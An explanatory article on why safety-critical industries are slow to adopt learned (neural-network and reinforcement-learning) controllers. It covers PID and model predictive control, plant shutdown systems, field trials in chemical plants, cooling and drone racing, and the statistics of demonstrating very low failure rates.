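# Why safety-critical industries resist learned controllers

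## Conventional controllers, learned controllers and the case for switching

An automatic controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and works out how to move its valves, motors or control surfaces. Chemical plants, aircraft and cars depend on them. For most of the past century, engineers have designed controllers by hand, using equations that describe the machine and rules of practice. A learned controller is a control rule, often a neural network, whose parameters come from data or from trial and error. Learned controllers have outperformed hand-designed ones in many tests, yet industries in which a control failure can kill people have adopted them slowly and mostly in minor roles. The reasons depend on what conventional controllers do, what a learned one would replace, and what other equipment stands between a control error and an accident.

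### Feedback and the PID rule

Suppose a valve fills a tank and a pump drains it. The operator wants to keep the liquid at two metres, a target engineers call the setpoint. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and computes a correction, and a motor on the inlet valve carries it out. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle, called a feedback loop, repeats. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introductory article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), compares feedback to driving by the rear-view mirror, because correction starts only after an error has appeared.

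The commonest rule for computing the correction is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, and AIChE estimates that 5 billion loops run on it. Write e for the error (setpoint minus measurement) and u for the controller's output. The rule is then

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd · de(t)/dt

where the integral runs from the start of operation to the present moment, and Kp, Ki and Kd are three adjustable numbers called gains.

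Suppose the valve normally stands 40% open and Kp is 20 percentage points per metre. The drain pump then speeds up, and holding the level now takes an opening of 50%. The proportional term supplies the extra ten points only when the level is half a metre low, so the level settles there. A larger gain reduces this error but makes the level oscillate, as the textbook chapter *PID Control* demonstrates in simulation. The integral term eliminates the error. While the level is low, the accumulated error keeps growing and the valve keeps opening, so the loop can settle only at zero error. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, describe it as a straight-line forecast of the error over a time equal to Kd divided by Kp.

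Three numbers determine how the rule behaves, and an engineer knows roughly what changing each one will do. Plants do not always set them well. Bernhardsson and Åström cite a 1993 article in which D. Ender reported that more than 30% of installed controllers ran in manual and about a quarter still had their default settings. A trial that compares a new controller with "the existing PID" may therefore be comparing it with one that is poorly tuned or running in manual.

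### Gain scheduling and model predictive control

One set of gains may not suit every condition. A movement of the elevator, the hinged surface on an aircraft's tail, has far more effect at high speed than at low speed. In gain scheduling, engineers design a separate set of gains for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, and the flight computer selects the set that matches the current conditions. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA paper, calls this the most prevalent form of adaptation in flight control. At any fixed flight condition, the aircraft flies on an ordinary controller that engineers have already checked in simulation and in the air. The method works only for conditions that engineers can list beforehand, which excludes most kinds of damage.

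Model predictive control (MPC) puts a repeated calculation in place of the fixed formula. It needs a mathematical model, f, that predicts the next state of the process (its levels, temperatures and so on) from the present state x and the control move u. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem in essentially this form:

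minimise V(x_N) + Σ l(x_k, u_k) over the moves u_0, …, u_(N−1)

subject to x_0 = the present state, x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k), and h(x_k, u_k) ≥ 0

Here l is the penalty for each step, for example energy used plus distance from target, and V estimates the total penalty beyond the N steps of the plan. The function h expresses the limits, for example that the tank level must stay between one and three metres and the valve cannot open beyond 100%. The computer finds the best sequence of moves, applies only the first, measures again and starts over. If no sequence satisfies every limit, the calculation has no answer, so engineers often turn hard limits into steep penalties. MPC can guarantee that the limits hold only if the plant behaves like the model.

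MPC has been available since the 1970s. In *Plantwide process control*, a set of lecture slides, Skogestad observes that refineries and petrochemical plants use it, but that it has not displaced PID as some predicted in the 1990s. He emphasizes the effort of building and maintaining it. MPC can run entirely on physical equations, with no learned components, yet process plants were still slow to adopt it, so distrust of neural networks cannot fully explain the slow adoption of learned controllers.

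### Where learning comes in

A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. As a controller, it takes in measurements and outputs an action. Engineers call this mapping from state to action a policy. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own. There are two main ways to find the weights.

In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert did in many situations and adjust a network's weights until its outputs match the record. The expert may be a human operator or another controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case in which researchers inferred a policy for a crystallisation process from the behaviour of an MPC scheme. A policy copied from an optimiser runs much faster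 than the optimiser itself, but the record gives no guidance for situations the expert never entered.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many trials, an update rule shifts the weights so that actions with a high total reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, often with later ones counting slightly less. For the tank, the reward might fall as the level strays from two metres and drop steeply if the tank overflows.

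That treatment of overflow differs from MPC's in a way that matters for safety. In MPC the limit is an explicit constraint, which the optimiser must satisfy or report failure. In ordinary reinforcement learning it is a penalty that training weighs against everything else in the reward, and an engineer cannot point to where the finished network encodes it. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) rates constraint handling as "immature" in reinforcement learning and "straightforward" in optimisation-based control. Reinforcement learning has the advantage in computing effort, because a trained policy needs almost no calculation in service.

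Skogestad doubts that learning suits process control at all. He argues that it requires a lot of data, which a plant produces only once it is running. Training in a simulator partly answers this objection, but it brings back the need for a model, and any errors in the model carry over to the policy unless engineers then correct the policy on the real process.

Engineers freeze a learned controller's weights before it enters service, so the network in use is the one that was tested. An online-learning controller instead keeps changing its parameters while it runs, which could help it handle emergencies that nobody can list in advance, such as the loss of a control surface. Jacklin pointed out that these changes could also make a healthy aircraft unflyable if the software malfunctioned, and as of 2008 the US aviation regulator had certified no such system. He also noted that these controllers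 adjust themselves according to their errors, so once control is good they have little to learn from, and their parameters may start to follow sensor noise. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to keep the learning reliable, but this makes control less steady.

The FAA now distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in its safety roadmap. The agency writes that designers can complete the safety work on a learned system during design and validation (reproduced in Urban Air Mobility News). It warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile" (quoted in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). Objections to online learning therefore do not necessarily apply to a frozen network, although people often conflate the two in debate.

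Engineers can also use learning in the model inside MPC. The function f may come from physics or from data, and Lawrence and colleagues describe hybrids in which a data-driven part corrects the predictions of physical equations. Learning doesn't change the cost function or the limits that engineers wrote. But a fault in the learned part produces a wrong forecast, which can still lead to a bad move near a limit. Lawrence and colleagues also caution that the correction may not improve predictions when conditions differ drastically from the training data.

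### Layers of control and the shutdown system

A large plant has many controllers, arranged in layers. In the basic layer, hundreds of loops, mostly PID, hold individual levels, flows and temperatures at their setpoints. Above them, a slower supervisory layer chooses the setpoints to make money, sometimes with MPC. Researchers have tried learning in both layers, and Bloor and colleagues note that many projects in the basic layer adjust or augment the PID controller rather than replace it.

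Better control earns money largely by letting a plant run closer to its limits. Skogestad calls the distance between setpoint and limit the back-off. For a limit that the plant must never cross, the back-off has to cover the measurement error plus the largest swing. If a reactor must stay below 200 °C, its sensor may be wrong by one degree and its temperature swings by up to five, the setpoint can be no higher than 194 °C. Halving the swing lets the setpoint rise to 196.5 °C. The higher setpoint leaves less margin, so it is safe only if the swing stays that small even in bad conditions.

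Separate from both layers stands the safety shutdown system. Beale and Dunford, in *Implementation of the IEC61508 Standard on a Chemical Plant Upgrade Project*, give the example of a storage tank under ordinary computer control, with a hard-wired device that closes the feed valve when a level switch detects that the tank is 95% full. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants such protection to be sufficiently independent of the control system that one fault does not disable both. The arithmetic that Beale and Dunford use shows what the arrangement achieves:

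accident frequency = demand rate × P1 × P2 × …

The demand rate is how often the process escapes normal control, and each P is the probability that one protective system fails when the plant needs it. In their example, control errors would cause a runaway reaction once in ten years. Emergency cooling fails at most once in 100 demands and pressure relief once in ten, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one accident in 10,000 years. A controller whose errors would cause a runaway once a year raises the accident frequency tenfold, even with the same protective systems.

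The multiplication also assumes that the protective systems work and fail independently. A shutdown system is a good reason to tolerate a less trusted controller only if someone maintains that system. *Buncefield*, a report by the UK regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed in 2005 after both of its level devices failed. The gauge stuck at 03:05, and none of its three alarms sounded because they all relied on its reading. The independent high-level switch also failed because the installers had not fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people.

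In an aircraft, flight-control computers hold the attitude, and the autopilot and flight-management system set their targets. Monitors, backup control modes and the crew protect the aircraft. In a car, engine and brake controllers are the lowest layer, with cruise control or lane keeping above them, and the driver or a separate fallback system takes over when something goes wrong.

### Assurance levels

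Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety. Approvers demand more of it when a failure would be worse. Process plants grade their safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function may fail between once in ten and once in 100 demands, and each further level cuts the permitted probability tenfold. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) A to E, and the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D. A is the strictest grade for aircraft but the least strict for cars. Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces belongs at DAL A because its failure could destroy the aircraft, while cabin entertainment normally belongs at DAL E.

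The level depends on the function, so the same neural network could face hardly any formal requirements when it suggests setpoints to a plant operator and the strictest when it moves an aircraft's elevator. HSE treats a plant's control system as safety-related once the safety case relies on it failing less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. If the safety case doesn't rely on an ordinary controller to that extent, the shutdown system can meet the stricter requirements instead. In many plants that system need only close valves or cut the power, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to shut down safely.

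### The case for adoption as five premises

The argument for replacing a conventional controller with a learned one usually starts from a trial result and ends with a recommendation to install. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The learned controller performs better in trials.
2. Those trials tell us about rare, dangerous failures.
3. Its developers can show this in a form that the approver accepts.
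4. The people who run it can adjust and understand it.
5. Whoever decides to install it gains more than they risk.

People can resist learned controllers by denying any one of these premises. A control engineer may accept every trial result and still reject premise 2, because a good month contains no emergencies. An aviation regulator might believe that a network is safe when its maker has no accepted way to demonstrate it. Premise 3 then fails, but that may be little evidence about the network itself. A plant manager can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth if the company would keep the savings but the manager would be blamed for an explosion.

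## What "better performance" has meant in trials and in service

Premise 1 is that learned controllers perform better in trials. This can mean that the controller did better on average, that its worst moment was less bad, or that it beat the best conventional controller engineers could have built for the job. A single trial can support the first reading and contradict the other two. In an invented example, a plant wants to save steam on a distillation column whose pressure must stay below 10 bar, and runs three controllers for a month each.

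| Controller | Average steam use (tonnes per hour) | Highest pressure in the month (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| PID loops as the plant had them | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| The same PID loops after retuning | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| Learned controller | 8.8 | 9.9 |

The learned controller used 12% less steam than the original loops, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that, but retuning the old loops would have saved 16%. The learned controller also took the column closest to its pressure limit. The pressure figures cover only one ordinary month.

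### Chemical plants

Since 2022 a learned controller has run a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant, formerly JSR's, in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Before then, automatic loops handled much of the process, but operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

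Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa, describes how the two companies introduced the controller. They built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement-learning policy in it. Engineers reviewed the policy's actions and trained it further if they could not explain its behaviour or see an energy benefit. For six months the policy only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic protective trips) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

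The first closed-loop test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and continued for about a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller. According to Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, the controller had run for more than four years by 2026 without model-related problems.

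Yokogawa, the vendor, reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual operation, but the figure covers only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa says the task was beyond PID and advanced process control (the industry's term for MPC and similar methods), but reports no side-by-side test with either. ENEOS picked the column because conventional control had not solved the problem there, and Sakura said the team did not want to replace loops that already worked well. Yokkaichi is therefore good evidence that a learned controller can run for years on a job that used to need people, but it offers hardly any evidence that one would beat a well-tuned MPC.

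A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several reinforcement-learning agents there directly control the unit that removes acid gases. The companies trained the agents in a simulator and extended their control in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. These too are vendor figures, and Yokogawa does not say what it measured them against. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them.

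### Cooling systems

The most careful field trial with a conventional baseline comes from buildings. It grew out of work at Google's data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system there, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the effects of various cooling actions, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. DeepMind announced in 2016 that its machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could equally be predictive control. The label matters little for trust, since learned networks determine the settings either way.

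Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar algorithm on two chiller plants, the equipment that makes cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the system generates about 100,000 candidate settings that respect fixed limits on the equipment. An ensemble of networks, trained separately on the same data, then predicts the consequences of each candidate a. In simplified form the choice is:

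minimise μ_E(a) + α · σ_E(a), subject to μ_c(a) + α · σ_c(a) ≤ u for every monitored reading c

Here μ_E is the ensemble's average prediction of energy use, and σ_E is the spread of its members' predictions. μ_c and σ_c are the same quantities for a reading such as a water temperature, u is that reading's limit, and α sets how heavily the spread counts against a candidate. The system occasionally tries a less certain option to collect new data. The team retrained the networks every day, so the system counts as an online-learning controller rather than a frozen one.

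The baseline was the rule-based controller of Trane, the company that supplied the building management systems. The team tuned this controller before the trials, which lasted three months each. The learned system and Trane's controller ran on alternate days, and the team discarded the two hours after every handover. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These precautions make the savings credible, although Google and Trane staff ran the trials themselves and did not test an MPC. They regarded the detailed physical model that MPC needs as too expensive to build and maintain for each building.

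Worst-case behaviour improved less. The learned system broke limits on sensor readings about as often as Trane's rules did, in some cases because the limits were too tight. It saved least in hot weather and at high demand, when the chillers ran near full capacity and left it few choices. Preparation also took a lot of expert work. Facility managers had to specify 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings, many of which they had never needed to write down. Networks trained on historical data often ignored the actions altogether, because the old controller had hardly varied them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

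### A fusion experiment and a drone race

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a hot plasma for fusion research. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these with one neural network, trained entirely in simulation, that commanded all 19 control coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second. The machine's usual controller started each plasma and then handed over to the network, which held several standard shapes and some unusual ones, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. This was an impressive demonstration of what a learned controller can do and how much design work it might save. However, the study did not compare the network with a retuned conventional controller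 over many repeated runs, so it supports premise 1 only loosely.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) directly compared a reinforcement-learning policy for drone racing with two controllers built on MPC, trajectory tracking and contouring control. Trajectory tracking follows a fastest-possible path computed beforehand. Contouring control balances progress along a path against distance from it and decides the timing in flight. The team designed all three with the same simple model of the drone, then tested them in a simulator based on that model, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

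| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no successful run | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no successful run | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple simulator, the learned policy was the slowest of the three and the only one that never failed. Its advantage grew as conditions departed from the model. But on the real drone it succeeded in only 85% of runs, failing roughly one in seven. Song and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which researchers limited the thrust available to trajectory tracking. That drone took 6.12 seconds a lap and completed every run. An airline would want the controller that always finishes, even if a racing team would take the faster one.

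To find out why learning won, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the same cost function that MPC uses for tracking. In both simulators it followed the path less accurately than MPC, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then used one learning algorithm to train two policies, one to follow the planned path and one to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the path-following policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate. They conclude that learning won because the learned policy could be trained directly on the real goal, without committing to a planned path that the drone might be unable to fly. That advantage is smaller in much of process control, where the task is to hold a temperature or a level at its setpoint.

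*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) adds that drones are hard to model accurately during violent manoeuvres, and that MPC requires so much computation that it has to plan over short horizons. Model-based racing has also improved since 2023. According to *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025), contouring control and its newer variant now fly more consistently than learned policies in repeated real-world trials, with comparable lap times.

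### Well-tuned rivals

Researchers who develop a learned controller put their effort into it and may compare it with a ready-made conventional one. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in four earlier papers on quadrotors, drones with four rotors. Each paper compared reinforcement learning with a geometric controller, a standard design with one feedback loop for position and another for attitude. In all four, the researchers had optimised the learned controller for the task's objective but not the geometric one. Some had also withheld information about the upcoming path that the geometric controller needs.

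Kunapuli and colleagues gave a learned and a geometric drone controller the same objective, practice tasks and advance information, and used a program to tune the geometric controller's eight gains. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the learned controller scored 14.2 out of a possible 15 and the geometric one 13.4. With an arm fixed to the drone, the learned controller scored 13.6 and the geometric one 13.8. The learned controller corrected large errors faster but settled with a slight offset, while the geometric controller's error fell to zero. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric one caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller caught 99% and the geometric one 97%.

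In another test, which bears on the worst case, they prepared both controllers in a simulator that left out the motors' delays and limits, then tested them with those included. The geometric controller scored 12.7 and the learned one 2.9. After training with realistic motors, the learned controller scored 13.1, slightly ahead of the geometric one. Its performance depended far more than the geometric controller's on whether the simulator used to prepare it had realistic motors.

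Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, made a similar effort to be fair to MPC by automatically tuning both it and the learned controllers on five simulated problems. They tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five training runs each. MPC won four of the five problems, including the one from process engineering, a stirred-tank reactor for which the model had the wrong reaction rates. On the reactor, MPC's average cost was 1,332, against 1,346 for the better learning algorithm. The gap is only about 1%, but that algorithm took two and a half hours of computing to train and tune and did not improve on MPC.

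They also worked out a way to predict such results before any training. The first step compares ordinary MPC with an imaginary MPC that knows every disturbance in advance:

κ = average of (1 − cost with perfect knowledge ÷ cost of ordinary MPC)

For the reactor, κ was 0.003, so even perfect foresight would have cut the cost by only 0.3%. The reactor responds slowly enough for feedback to correct the model's errors. If κ is large, a second step checks whether the model's errors follow a learnable pattern. In one version of a classic test problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, κ was 0.88 but the errors were pure noise, and learning again did worse than MPC. In another version, the model omitted friction and an uneven track, κ was 0.98, and the errors had a strong pattern. One learning algorithm beat MPC in all five runs, with about 8% lower cost, but the other failed to train. An engineer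 could also have added the missing forces to the MPC's model, but the comparison did not test this.

Schulte and colleagues cite work on adaptive cruise control in which learning beat MPC when the model was badly wrong and roughly matched it otherwise. Bloor and colleagues report a bioprocess study in which a learned policy outperformed nonlinear MPC, which uses a model with curved rather than straight-line relationships. The policy was trained first on an approximate model and then on the true process, so it could correct for the model's errors. Hard limits favour conventional control, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) presents a chemical process with several of them, for which standard reinforcement learning struggles to find a suitable policy. Combining learned and conventional control can work better than either method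 alone, as Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* when they put a PID layer inside a learned policy for a simulated reactor.

Premise 1 therefore holds for some jobs and fails for others. Learned controllers have done well where operators worked by hand, fixed rules missed savings, or nobody could write an accurate model. Where a decent model exists and engineers have tuned the MPC, the evidence gives a plant little reason to switch. Some apparent resistance may be a correct judgement that the existing controller is good enough.

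### What industry has installed

A small number of industrial plants were already using neural networks for control in the 1990s. *A Survey of Industrial Model Predictive Control Technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports how many MPC systems vendors had installed by 1999, roughly 4,500 linear and 93 nonlinear. The nonlinear group included products from Pavilion Technologies that used a neural network as the process model. Distrust is one possible reason why so few plants used neural networks. Another is that a plant running close to a fixed setpoint behaves almost linearly, so a nonlinear model offers little extra benefit.

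Two later surveys asked practitioners how much impact different control methods had. *A Survey on Industry Impact and Challenges Thereof* (Samad, 2017) collected ratings from 23 members of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. All of them rated PID as having high impact, and 78% said the same of MPC. The figure for "intelligent control", which includes neural networks and fuzzy logic, was 35%, and nearly as many saw little or no impact. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with different respondents, found 91% for PID, 62% for MPC and 24% for intelligent control. The figure for intelligent control rose to 59% when the question was about future impact, so respondents expected more from these methods than they had yet seen. Both surveys collected opinions from small groups, and both predate the Yokkaichi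 trial.

More recent reviews suggest that learning has spread mainly in supporting roles. Lawrence and colleagues find that machine learning has spread furthest in soft sensors, programs that estimate a quantity the plant cannot easily measure, such as product purity, from quantities it can. They place reinforcement learning among methods with "some niche applications". *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) covers 62 studies selected from two research databases. About half dealt with process control, and 31% came from the chemical industry. Most of the studies tested their controllers only in simulation. The review included only journal articles and conference papers, so it would miss installations that companies announce in press releases.

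Paz Ramos and Busboom draw five priorities for adoption from these studies:

- Researchers need to move from simulation to controlled pilots on physical equipment. No standard procedure exists for transferring a policy from a simulator to a real plant.
- Learning methods need verifiable guarantees of safety and stability under industrial limits.
- Training must depend less on data from the real plant, for instance by using digital twins, detailed simulations of a particular installation. Only 6.4% of the studies combined the two.
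- Operators need to be able to interpret what a controller is doing before they will trust it.
- The field lacks shared benchmarks and reporting standards, which makes results hard to compare.

The first and last items concern the quality of the evidence, and they weaken premise 1 itself. The stability item has a technical basis, since Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure stable control or remove lasting offsets from the setpoint, as plant operators expect. In *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* (2024), Lin, Chen and colleagues add that learned policies are sensitive to differences between model and plant and cope poorly with sudden changes in operating conditions. They also argue that the process industry demands more safety and stability than robotics does, which is a reason to be cautious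 about applying drone results to reactors. Because the review draws on research papers, its list reflects the obstacles researchers see. A survey of plant managers might have ranked maintenance costs or blame after an accident near the top.

### Refusal, delay and confinement

"Resistance" covers three kinds of behaviour. An industry may refuse learned controllers whatever evidence their makers offer. It may accept them in principle but delay using them while it waits for methods, standards or experience. Or it may confine them to jobs where a mistake would do little harm or another system would catch it. Better trial results could end a delay, but they would not persuade an industry that has decided to refuse.

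Aviation comes closest to refusing learned controllers, mainly those that keep learning in service. It is delaying frozen networks, which the FAA's roadmap treats more favourably.

Carmakers widely use learned software to interpret camera images, but conventional code generally still runs the engine and brake loops. Waymo's driverless taxis rely more heavily on learned components and, by the company's own analysis, have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

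Operators of buildings and data centres have resisted learned controllers the least. A poor decision there usually wastes energy or reduces comfort, and the building management system can override it. If learned cooling controllers are still not widely used, the reason may be the work of preparing each site more than fear of accidents.

Process plants mostly confine learned controllers. They have used neural networks since the 1990s, so they have not refused learning outright. ENEOS has an explicit policy of using it only for jobs that PID and MPC have not solved, and Sakura said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". There is also some delay. ENEOS required six months of advisory use and about a year of trials before it formally adopted a controller for two valves. The limits seem to be loosening at Fadhili, where several learned agents control the core of a gas-treatment unit,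 although they still work through the plant's existing control system and its safety functions.

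## How much evidence a very low failure rate requires

A steam saving shows up within weeks, but a fault that would cause an accident once in fifty years will probably not show up in any trial of practical length. Premise 2, that trials tell us about rare, dangerous failures, therefore depends on how much a trial without failures can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

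P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ is high, a long run without failure is unlikely, so such a run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the observed run a probability below 5%. After n hours without failure, the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is not enough to show that.

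The first closed-loop test at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840 per hour, or one failure in about twelve days. If the controller then ran for four years (about 35,000 hours) without a break or a failure, the bound falls to about one failure in 16 months. HSE's threshold for treating a control system as safety-related is 10⁻⁵ failures an hour. To show that a controller fails less often than that, a plant would need 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. Four good years would provide only about an eighth of those hours, although they are strong evidence about steam and product quality.

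The rule also assumes that conditions in service match those in the test, that the controller does not change, and that someone notices every failure. If any of these is false, the real bound is higher than 3/n.

### Aviation's target and the limits of testing

Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need a century and would carry passengers throughout. On the ground, a thousand computers running the software day and night would need about 340 years, and their inputs would have to be realistic the whole time.

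*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the lengthening gaps between failures. These models still require too much testing because the remaining faults are rare and take longest to appear. Redundancy also requires too much testing. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers would have to show that the two programs almost never fail together, which would take about as much testing as the original target required.

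Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is

P(survive s more hours) = t / (t + s)

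When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the original paper two decades earlier.

These arguments apply to all software. A program may meet the target even though no test can prove that it does. Airliners already rely on such programs. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that a British regulator admitted that nobody could fully verify the Airbus A320's software.

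Safety standards reflect this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but notes that this testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation's software standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers did not trust the available methods. Regulators therefore judge how developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software. This evidence is also indirect, since researchers have not established how much each required practice lowers the failure rate.

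### Why the limit may count more against learned software

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes as many test hours for a neural network as for hand-written code. An assessor who rejects a network because nobody has tested it for 3 billion hours would have to reject every existing autopilot as well. Any argument for treating learned software more strictly therefore needs a reason other than the lack of test hours.

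The best explanation for the resistance may be that reviewers can't trace requirements through a trained network. With conventional code, a reviewer can find the lines that carry out a requirement and check the matching test. Engineers who train a network choose the data or the reward, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The regulator therefore loses much of the evidence that normally makes up for the missing test hours. This is a good reason to demand some other form of proof, but it doesn't show that networks fail more often.

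Changed operating conditions are a weaker reason to resist learned controllers, because they can invalidate any controller's test record. In the drone experiments, unexpected conditions hurt the learned controller most in the tests by Kunapuli and colleagues, but least in those by Song and colleagues. The stronger objection is that assessors find it hard to predict whether changed conditions will hurt a learned controller more or less than the alternatives. With a reasonable model of the process, an engineer can calculate how far the process may change before a PID loop becomes unstable. Such a simple calculation is rarely possible for a large network.

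Strictly, any change to a controller, including retraining, resets n to zero. With conventional code, engineers can often show that an edit affects only one function and concentrate their new tests there, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling system daily, so no version ran for more than about 24 hours. If only those hours counted, the upper bound from the rule of three would be one failure every eight hours, even after a three-month trial. That bound is too pessimistic, because each day's networks probably behaved much like the previous day's, but an assessor can't use the rule to decide how much of the old record still counts and has to make a judgment. Engineers can avoid this problem by freezing the weights, but it returns with the next update.

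Updates can also fail to fix a fault. Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had fully deployed software to keep its taxis from passing stopped school buses. A year later America's road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* quotes the agency's finding that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025.

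### What driverless miles show about injuries

Cars are the best test of these limits because driverless fleets now cover enough distance for the statistics to matter. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the rule of three to this rate. They found that driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrives at 291 million miles.

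Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, they would cause about 43 over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 11, so the difference becomes convincing only at about this distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives the same 5 billion miles as RAND's figure for a 20% improvement. It also warns that the bell-curve approximation behind such estimates is inaccurate when crashes are few.

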